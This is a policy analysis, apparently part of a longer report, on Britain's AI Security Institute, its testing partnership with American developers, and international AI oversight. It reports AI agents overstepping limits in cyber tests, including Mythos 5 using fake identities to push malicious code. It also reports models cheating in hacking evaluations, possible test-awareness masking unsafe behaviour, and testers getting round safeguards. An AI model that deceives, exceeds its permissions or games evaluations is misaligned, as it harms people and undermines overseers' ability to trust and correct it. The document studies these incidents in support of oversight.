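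UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had what they needed. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that several cases came close to causing harm.

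UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, but said in August that it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. The finding is better evidence for longer testing than for a brief check before launch. A week earlier, the institute had reported that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes any single score from such tests harder to interpret.

In October the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the incident in simulations to study why the model had behaved this way. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. The pattern was strongest in Mythos 5, but models from other companies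 produced similar results.

A developer could dismiss bad behaviour in a test on the grounds that the model thought the situation wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still count such behaviour as important evidence, because a model could mistake a real situation for a simulation and behave the same way.

### How Anthropic responded

In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic put the emphasis on the test, calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By 23 October, when it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the British study, it was also examining the model's conduct. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos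 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in the two organisations' follow-up tests, but that the organisations disagreed about why. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models are better at recognising a test. If the second is right, the models may be safer only while someone is checking. Developers have an interest in the first explanation, so it is useful to have a tester who can publicly argue for the second.

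It is unclear how much of Anthropic's investigation was due to UK AISI. Days before UK AISI published its report, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during its own tests. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic had paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, before the British incident began. Anthropic would probably have looked into this kind of behaviour anyway, but the British case gave it a much clearer example of deception.

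### What the incident did to the tester's standing

Security specialists criticised the institute's precautions. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the agents had run without any network restrictions. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and the disclosure the right decision, but agrees that monitoring should have been in place from the start.

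The institute accepted much of this. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and it planned an outside review by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It also began checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. By October, open internet access was no longer standard. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

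There is little sign that the incident reduced the institute's access. OpenAI supplied GPT-6 Astra for testing before its September release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, four weeks after the disclosure, but it cited coordination with the American government, and nobody involved has publicly blamed the incident. The incident may still have helped anyone in Washington who wanted American agencies to test first, because it showed that the institute's security was imperfect. American companies were poorly placed to make that argument, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all let agents reach real systems during tests that summer.

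The disclosure helped the case for regulation in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, said on 6 August that the findings made it more urgent to pass the bill by the end of the year. Few British test results have had such a visible effect on American politics, although the bill's sponsors already wanted it to pass.

### Has a British finding stopped a release?

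No public evidence shows that a British test finding has stopped or delayed a release. The institute's index of publications from February 2024 to October 2026 lists no such case. A developer could have postponed a launch without telling anyone why, but the institute would have had reason to mention it by now to show its worth, and the company to show its caution.

GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a test case. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an evaluation the institute ran before the model's public release. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, and another AI model simulated the outside world so that nothing could reach real people. GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI had already released the model when the institute published its warning on 28 September.

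OpenAI may have thought its filters were enough, since they are meant to block this kind of activity, or it may have made unannounced changes. Even so, the institute found before launch that a model behaved worse than its predecessors in an important respect, and this did not visibly affect the launch.

Supporters of the institute can argue that the number of releases it has stopped is a poor measure of its work. If testers join early and a company fixes problems as they arise, as OpenAI did between May and August 2025, there may be no reason left to stop the release. This argument is fair for safeguards, which a company can often repair in weeks, but less convincing for a model's tendency to deceive people or ignore limits, which may take further training to correct.

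| Outcome | Clearest case | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, 2025 | The companies |
| Release altered | Safeguards strengthened before GPT-5's launch | OpenAI |
| Release stopped or delayed | None known | No one |
| Method adopted by others | American institute's use of Inspect for o1, 2024 | Both institutes |
| Public warning | GPT-6 Astra and the July incident, 2026 | UK AISI |
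| No visible effect | Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Both institutes |

### Why the published record may mislead

Reports of the fixes came from the companies, and reports of the warnings from the government testers. When the two companies published their accounts in September 2025, the AI Security Institute issued only a short note referring readers to those accounts. The claim that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release comes from the annual report of the government department that runs it.

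Developers and government institutes both gain from describing the testing as useful. A developer can tell customers that government experts have examined its safeguards, and an institute can show ministers what they get for their money. Neither has much reason to publish a finding that the company ignored, because the institute would risk its access to the next model and the company would look reckless. The published cases are therefore likely to be those in which the company acted on the findings.

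NIST and OpenAI also assign credit differently. NIST, which houses CAISI, attributed the 2025 improvements to CAISI's research, done in partnership with UK AISI. OpenAI credits the British team alone with the largest group of reports. American officials who accept NIST's version would have less reason to think they need British testers.

Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing an unrepaired weakness would help attackers. But the institute has also published criticism of GPT-6 Astra and an incident report listing its own mistakes. The criticism appeared four days after Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back new models, when a tester that feared losing access had strong reason to stay quiet. This is some evidence against the worry that dependence on developers softens British criticism, though it doesn't show what the institute chose to leave out.

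### What would settle it

A public log of findings and responses would replace much of this guesswork. For each model, it would record when testers received access, which version they tested, how many days remained before release, and how many serious flaws they reported. It would also record whether the developer fixed each flaw before release, fixed it later, disputed it or did nothing. Technical details could stay secret until the developer had repaired the flaw. Software security already works roughly this way, and in September 2025 the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting those practices to AI safeguards.

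The log would also need to show what the developer already knew. Before receiving the British results, the developer could give an independent auditor a sealed list of the flaws its own staff had found. Suppose British testers reported 20 flaws, 14 of them already on the sealed list, and the developer fixed five of the other six before launch. The British testers would have influenced five fixes, and a press release about 20 flaws would have exaggerated their effect fourfold.

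The gap in access in September 2026 allows a rougher check. Researchers could compare the flaws found after release in models the British had tested with those found in models they had not. Because there are so few models, their safeguards all differ, and Americans tested some of them, the comparison could detect only a large effect.

Developers might refuse to take part in a log, and the institute cannot compel them. But it could publish its own entries without a new law, starting with the dates it received each model and the number of flaws it reported. Developers would then have to decide whether to leave their response column blank.

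## What does the smaller partner give up?

UK AISI cannot make developers respond to its findings because Britain has never passed a law giving it that power. Some critics of the partnership see the lack of such a law as one concession Britain makes in return for American goodwill. The partnership may also lead ministers to hold back criticism of Washington, make the country too reliant on American suppliers, and stop the institute from sharing what it learns with the public and other governments.

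Even if all of this is true, Britain has given something up for access only where it would have acted differently without the partnership. A government that wanted growth, or wanted to avoid a fight over regulation, might have made the same choices with no access to protect.

### The Paris declaration

Much of the suspicion dates from an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Sixty national governments, including China's, endorsed the closing statement, according to the Law Gazette, but Britain and the United States did not. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025).

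The Law Gazette thought Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain found it too vague, while the American vice president, JD Vance, used the summit to warn against too much regulation. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it difficult to pinpoint what Britain disagreed with. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated Britain's reasons to a member of the House of Lords in almost the same words. This shows that the government had a settled position, but the reply doesn't explain how it was reached.

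Washington had reportedly objected to references to "sustainable and inclusive" AI, but Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit, which suggests it was not simply imitating the United States. In any case, refusing to sign the declaration hurt Britain's reputation somewhat but did not reduce its power, since the declaration was mainly symbolic.

### The institute's new remit

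Later that month Peter Kyle renamed the institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its work. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa describes this as a turn towards American priorities. She notes that the institute's public materials stopped mentioning "societal impacts" and "public accountability". She also contrasts a narrow focus on outside attackers with concern for the full range of risks, including accidental ones.

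The institute's agenda has narrowed less than that contrast suggests. Its most prominent findings in 2026, on Mythos 5's fake identities and GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, were about what models do of their own accord. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the Americans did, so it may have been anticipating Washington's wishes but was not copying the American institute. Kyle's priorities, which included fraud and child sexual abuse, would have appealed to British voters anyway.

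The institute lost its role in studying discrimination. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) largely covers such harms, including prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities. The committee found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Developers had already given the institute early access in 2024, when its remit was broader, so there is little reason to think they required the change.

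### The missing bill

In July 2025 Twycross wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", provided it fitted a broader global approach. By December 2026 there was still no timetable for a bill.

At the Labour Party's 2026 conference, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban.

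Narayan's argument also doesn't account for the models that British people use, which companies mostly train abroad. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in Britain, it dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence the training had happened there.

Two parliamentary committees have pressed for stronger AI law. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, and its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator able to enforce it, according to the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended, among other measures, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The government's reply to the Joint Committee on 20 November emphasised the work of existing regulators. On 30 November Andy Burnham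 indicated to MPs that common international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The explanations have changed over sixteen months but the outcome has not, so probably none of them is the whole reason. The most direct evidence of concern about Washington comes from PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026), which reports that days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms. This shows that officials feared an American reaction, but not that anyone gave up a bill in exchange for early access to models, because trade and tariffs alone would have been reason enough for that fear.

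The main rival explanation is that the government wants economic growth. The human rights committee says the government's approach to AI has focused on its benefits for growth, and a government with that aim would be slow to regulate AI companies whatever Washington thought. Because growth policy and American preferences both discourage legislation, British decisions alone cannot show which mattered more, but other countries' choices provide some evidence.

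### Britain among twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines and strategies in twenty jurisdictions, as they stood at the end of July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Britain is well supplied with documents and short of binding rules:

| Jurisdiction | Instruments | Legally binding | What the binding ones cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 16 | 2 | Single sectors |
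| Singapore | 13 | 3 | Two cover single sectors, one covers AI generally |
| South Korea | 5 | 2 | AI businesses, including model developers |
| Japan | 5 | 0 | – |

Britain is not unusual in this. About half the jurisdictions have no binding AI rules of their own, and bills have stalled or are pending in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada was unlikely to pass a general AI law because its priority was commercialisation. As far as is known, none of these countries had early access like Britain's to protect. Britain stands out more for how much the state does itself, accounting for a third of all provisions that make a public authority responsible for assessing AI's wider risks.

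South Korea is the most useful comparison because it depends on American military protection at least as heavily as Britain does, yet its 2025 Framework Act requires AI businesses to assess and manage risks. The survey's summary lists only the EU as legally requiring developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings also count an article of the Korean act. In June 2026 Britain signed an American-led statement that endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation. South Korea and Germany, which is subject to the EU's AI Act, also signed it, according to Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026). American allies can evidently sign such statements and still have binding laws.

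This weakens but does not refute the claim that the partnership explains Britain's lack of a bill. South Korea has less early access to lose, and the survey leaves out national security instruments and voluntary company commitments, where a British bargain over access would most likely appear.

### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The technology memorandum of September 2025 shows what Washington has asked for. American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and CoreWeave promised £31 billion of investment alongside it, according to TechInformed. The memorandum's preamble, published by the White House, praises both countries' "pro-innovation legal and regulatory regimes". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described the deal as a way to export American technology and advance such policies worldwide, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity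 Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government had given AI companies no guarantees on copyright, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. She also said the deal excluded digital taxes.

Washington paused its US$40 billion technology deal with Britain in December 2025. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, food standards and digital services tax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The US Trade Representative had already complained in its *Fact Sheet* in May that Britain would not give up the tax. British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away digital rules or taxes.

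Talks restarted in February 2026, but in late October the two sides were still stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety (Kirkwood 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Britain's clearest sign that it might give ground came in August, when, after Trump threatened 100% tariffs, it said it might reconsider the tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

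Britain has therefore kept most of the rules that Washington has openly complained about, and when it wavered, the issue was tariffs rather than testing. UK AISI also kept its access while the deal was only partly revived, testing Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release in June. This is some evidence that early access did not depend on trade concessions. But the memorandum ties cooperation between the institutes to the wider trade talks, so Washington could still ask for concessions in return.

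### Dependence on American suppliers

Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, warns that relying on large American cloud companies makes it hard for Britain to change supplier and weakens its control over data. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* argues that Britain negotiated from relative strength and did not have to deepen this dependence. If that is right, Britain chose to deepen it, mostly to attract investment.

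The investment has not been reliable. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for a planned AI supercomputer at Loughton in Essex, as delays in getting grid power threatened the project, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). One customer's decision was enough to put the plan in doubt, without an American official having to intervene.

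Countries without a testing partnership rent the same American clouds, so the partnership did not create this dependence, though it may make ministers more comfortable with that dependence. Unlike the Polaris missiles, which Britain could keep in its own submarines, a cloud service depends on the supplier every day. Britain can still look elsewhere. In June 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, said Britain and the EU should explore a technology partnership like the American one, according to Martuscelli (2026), in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*.

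### Speaking out and staying quiet

Burnham publicly contradicted Trump at the United Nations in September 2026, calling for a single set of global principles for frontier AI hours after Trump had told the same audience that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described the two as on a collision course. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers three weeks earlier, so the speech did not cause that. The testers regained access in October without Burnham retracting anything.

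Burnham has criticised the technology and the pace of its development more than American decisions. When he set out four principles to MPs in November, including human control and independent verification, he presented them as part of a conversation about global guardrails and credited the word "guardrails" to Trump (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). When Washington restricted access to models that year, British ministers lobbied in private and were careful in public. Allies often behave this way, whether or not they have testers to protect. New Zealand lost much of its American intelligence because of a policy it made law, not because of speeches, and Britain has not yet passed an AI law that might provoke Washington in the same way.

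Secrecy is a more direct result of the partnership, because UK AISI's agreements with developers limit what it can share. British taxpayers often cannot read the results of tests they fund. The government has offered other countries the institute's expertise, which is easier to share than its findings.

Some of this secrecy would exist under any arrangement, because a regulator also has to protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details. But without a law, the company has much more say over what stays secret. At the November hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told the government that intervention was needed.

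### What European law has secured

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to test them by trying to provoke failures. Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model and require changes, and it can fine companies that do not comply. Under the Act's timetable, the duties on developers began to apply in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

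It is unclear whether the Commission has formally used its enforcement powers against a frontier developer. As far as press accounts show, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 through talks rather than a legal demand. ENISA began testing the model five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, so those powers may have helped, although ENISA does not hold them itself.

Goodwill has so far given Britain earlier access than the EU. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release in June, about three months before ENISA began testing. The Commission's powers are mainly for supervising models already on the European market, so they do not guarantee early access. They also could not protect European users from another American order like the one in June.

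After a model's release, Europe has the stronger legal position. During the September hold, the Commission could in principle have demanded fuller access to the new models than British testers had, and fined a company that refused. That advantage is theoretical until the Commission uses it. The EU's detailed testing rules are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it, and those rules do not always require an outside tester.

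Britain could try to combine the two approaches, but developers' wariness of the EU's AI Office suggests that UK AISI benefits from not being a regulator. Under a badly designed British law, the institute might therefore lose the companies' trust even if Washington did not object. Giving the legal powers to a separate regulator, as Sobel suggests, would reduce that risk.

### What Britain could have used alone

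Defenders of British policy can reply that the country gave up little it could have used alone. The Paris declaration had no legal force. A British law demanding early access might only have delayed American products. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and the EU's law has not produced earlier access. Chatham House considers dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable for middle powers, and aligning with one of those two countries is among the four strategies it recommends.

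This reply is convincing about control over how American companies train and release their models, but less so about what happens inside Britain. Parliament could require companies that sell AI there to report serious incidents, and could protect whistleblowers who work there, which would fill two of the gaps the Commons business committee identified. Complying with these rules would be much easier for a developer than giving early access to its models, so a company would have less reason to leave the market over them.

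Japan imposes conditions on AI suppliers without a general AI law. Its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before a system goes into use and again after a major update to the model. The rules bind only companies that sell to the government, but American developers want those contracts. Britain could attach similar conditions to its own purchases without American permission, and UK AISI could advise on the tests.

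## Do these partnerships help or hinder global oversight?

Most governments will never test an unreleased frontier model. They rely on what Britain, the United States and the developers choose to tell them, so the British-American partnership matters even to countries outside it.

Supporters of these partnerships think two capable institutes working closely together produce testing methods, evidence and warnings that everyone can use. Critics think such pairs leave most countries dependent on summaries and exclude China, whose companies build most of the strongest models outside the United States. Both sides can be partly right, because institutes can share their methods much more easily than their findings.

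### The International Network

The main channel between the pair and other governments is the International Network, which first met in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China, India and Brazil are not members. The Network has no power over developers and cannot make its members share anything.

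In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported that Britain would coordinate it. The American institute hosted the members in San Diego that month, and NIST said afterwards that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in their discussions.

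The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight principles that the members agreed on, including that evaluators should state their objectives, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. The members did not settle what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, which is the question that matters most to countries outside the pair.

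### Three joint tests

For the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the results. On a set of school maths problems, the Americans measured 96.4% accuracy, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to two small choices about how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much they let the model write. After correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

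They found a larger gap on a reading test that included unanswerable questions. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the Americans, 77.5 for the Singaporeans and 73.3 for the British. This time the scores differed because the Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had worked on improving their instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones.

Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model that scored 80 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge. With results like these, the American score would trigger the safeguards and the British score would not, even though both teams ran the same test on the same model. Governments therefore need common methods before they can enforce a common limit, and capable institutes have to develop those methods. But the maths test is also a reason not to leave the work to one or two of them, because Singapore might never have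 noticed its error if it had been the only tester.

The second test, in February 2025, covered ten languages and two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI grader judged whether the models' answers were safe, and people who knew each language checked its judgements. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2025) reports that the checkers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. Yet *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest rate of disagreement as 18.9%, for Japanese. Britain and the United States could not have found these errors without people who read the languages.

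The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that two AI graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. In the hacking tests, the agents ran into software bugs on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so a low score did not always mean a weak model.

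None of the published accounts mentions an unreleased model. The members learned how to test models through the exercises, but did not get to see early what American companies were about to sell.

### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each member did in the three exercises. Britain and Singapore led part of every exercise and ran models each time. The United States led only the first, and Japan helped lead the second. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, while France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office each did so once. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs.

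Britain and Singapore therefore formed the inner circle in the Network's joint tests. The inner circle that critics describe, Britain and the United States, tests unreleased models, and the Network's exercises did not widen it. Wealth does not fully explain who ran the models, since Canada is rich and its role was close to Kenya's.

Kenya had a limited role in the third exercise. Its staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran on its own platform and scored with its own instruments. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya was responsible for Kiswahili. Kenyan staff are credited as co-authors, but the records do not show that they could have repeated the evaluation themselves. Adan and colleagues argue that contributing without control over the models, methods or priorities can entrench dependence.

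Their evidence is limited, because a published report may leave out a smaller institute's work and the records do not show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a bigger role. Taking part may also build skill. In July 2025 the Koreans ran only variations on Singapore's tests. A year later Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether agents mishandle private data in twelve routine tasks. That study, done without Britain or the United States, is an example of the independent capacity that the Network's supporters hope it will create.

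### The guidance of July 2026

The guidance on testing models that Britain had promised for July 2026 has appeared. Network members completed it around the time they met in Seoul that month, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It is a Network document rather than a purely British one, and is aimed at independent evaluators.

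*Best Practice* (2026), published under the Network's new initials, NAAIMES, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, check whether a test has become too easy to tell strong models apart, and score every model by the same rules. It also recommends comparing automated grades with human judgements on a sample of answers, a precaution the joint tests had shown to be necessary.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Those areas include most of what UK AISI is known for, such as its work on OpenAI's safeguards and its report on Mythos 5. A government that followed the guidance could measure how many questions a model answers correctly, but would learn little about whether its safeguards work. The members plan to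 write about agents next.

### What to share about a biological finding

At their first meeting the Network's members promised to share research, test results and tools "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way for the British and American institutes to decide what was appropriate. Her framework asks two questions about each piece of information:

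1. Could it include a company's sensitive secrets?
2. Could it help someone build more capable AI, or threaten national security, if it leaked?

If both answers are no, the institutes should share the information with the Network by default. If either answer is a clear yes, they should withhold it for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

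Suppose that two weeks before an American model's release, UK AISI gets round its safeguards and finds that it gives a novice correct advice on a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Thurnherr's categories would divide that finding as follows:

| Part of the finding | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The testers' standard for what counts as serious help | Share by default |
| The software that ran the test | Share by default |
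| The questions, and the way round the safeguards | Case by case |
| A forecast that rival models will soon do the same | Case by case |
| The result, before the model's release | Withhold from the Network |
| The result, after the model's release | Case by case |
| Access to the unreleased model | Withhold from the Network |

Japan would learn how British testers define serious help, but not that a model had just met that definition. This would matter little if the developer fixed the flaw before launch. Otherwise, people in Japan could use the model on release day, while their government might hear of the danger weeks later or not at all. The British and American institutes published their 2024 joint results only after the models were on sale, and they left out the British biology findings.

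Thurnherr has good reasons for caution. A company whose secrets leaked might stop cooperating, and a terrorist could use the testers' questions and method as a guide. When the subject is biology, both the questions and the method therefore seem to belong in the withheld category under her own second question. She accepts that her categories are broad and that some topics are more sensitive than others.

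British officials could warn the other members that a forthcoming model helps with a particular kind of biological work, and advise them to check their controls on laboratory supplies, without revealing the test questions or how the testers got round the safeguards. Thurnherr's framework does not clearly allow for this, because it puts all pre-release results in the same category.

The Canadian government's approach would be more open. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted governments and developers. It suggests that testers could securely send even their methods for defeating safeguards to government bodies such as the Network's members. Canada would mostly receive such information, which may make openness look more attractive. The post does not discuss whether testers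 should share the information before a model's release.

Thurnherr's framework would let each institute decide for itself whether to work with third parties. The intelligence alliance's rule was stricter and required one partner's consent before the other could work with anyone else. In practice, Britain might still need permission from Washington or the developer to pass on the biological finding, and the governments waiting for a warning would have no say in the decision.

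### The Manchester Compact

The Network excludes China and focuses on measurement, so Andy Burnham is seeking an agreement through the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil. In September 2026 more than 20 leaders issued a joint statement on AI. That month Burnham also presented Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement, according to a Politico report recounted in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

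By the end of November the plan had a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office published:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

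UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, ahead of Britain's presidency in 2027. A government with no experience of testing frontier models would struggle to draft such standards, which supports the case for a capable institute. The plan also means a close American ally will write the first version. Other countries will have a fair chance to influence it only if they have the time and staff to study it, and the Network's record suggests that many will not.

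The G20 works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are not legally binding. Either the United States or China could therefore block the compact or reduce it to generalities. Chatham House thinks Britain needs the support of both. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Britain has put international agreement ahead of its own AI bill, so it could end up with neither if the talks stall.

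A crisis might change the politics. Chatham House (2026) argues in a March report that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore, and gives the 1986 Chernobyl disaster as one example. Within five months, governments agreed a convention on giving early notice of nuclear accidents, and the Soviet Union signed it. The second guardrail resembles that convention and may be the easiest for rivals to accept, since a country can report an accident without letting foreign inspectors in.

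The shocks of 2026 have so far produced much less. A cyber-attack on Britain's work and pensions department followed July's Mythos 5 incident, and Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The British response includes a cyber security bill and the compact, but neither event has led to an international rule. Perhaps neither was serious enough, but the same could be said of any crisis that changes little, which makes Chatham House's theory hard to test.

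### Checking an agreement between Washington and Beijing

Some hope middle powers could verify an agreement between the two leading AI countries. For example, the United States and China might each promise to test whether any large new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any that could. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but wouldn't want the other's inspectors near its own models. Inspectors from a third country could examine both countries' models and report only whether each country had kept its promise.

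Britain has the skill to act as a verifier between the United States and China, but it lacks equal access to their models, and a verifier cannot do its job if one of the parties can cut off its access. Britain usually sees Chinese models only after their release, and the September hold showed that Washington can interrupt its early access to American ones.

Trust would be even harder to establish. Britain shares intercepted communications with the United States by default, so Chinese officials would have reason to assume that anything a British inspector saw would reach American intelligence. UK AISI also assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, which would make it hard to present British testers to Beijing as neutral. *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) describes AI safety as one of the few openings for cooperation between Britain and China. That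 supports talking to Beijing, which requires much less trust than inspecting Chinese laboratories.

The Korean armistice of 1953 is a precedent for using third countries to check an agreement between American and Chinese forces. It set up a supervisory commission of neutral countries, with Sweden and Switzerland nominated by the American-led United Nations Command, and Poland and Czechoslovakia by the North Korean and Chinese side. To count as neutral, a country needed only to have sent no combat troops to Korea. Each side had inspectors it trusted, but the two sides quarrelled over whether the inspections were working, and the United Nations Command ended them in the south in 1956.

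On that model, Britain could be one of the American nominees on a mixed team, with China choosing others, so it would not have to pretend to be neutral. Singapore might be a better choice to lead the team, because it has led part of every joint test and, despite close military ties with the United States, is not a treaty ally. But in May 2026 its government had no direct access to Mythos, so it would need new rights from the companies or Washington.

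Technical design could reduce the amount of trust that oversight requires. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on ways for inspectors to confirm that an object was a nuclear warhead without learning its design. AI inspectors could similarly run an agreed test in a developer's building and take away only a pass or a fail. If they used open-source software such as Inspect, Chinese and American engineers could both check its code. Inspectors would still need to know that the developer had supplied the real model and had no other model elsewhere, and they could not establish either through skill in testing.

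### Evidence still to come

The critics' case depends partly on what would happen without the partnership. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British testers before its launch, other countries gained nothing, and Britain had no findings of its own to pass on. If the partnership ended, the secrets would stay with the companies and the American government. The partnership hinders oversight most directly when Britain wants to warn another country and a developer or the American government refuses permission. UK AISI could publish the number of such refusals each year without naming the models, and any refusals would strengthen the critics' case considerably.

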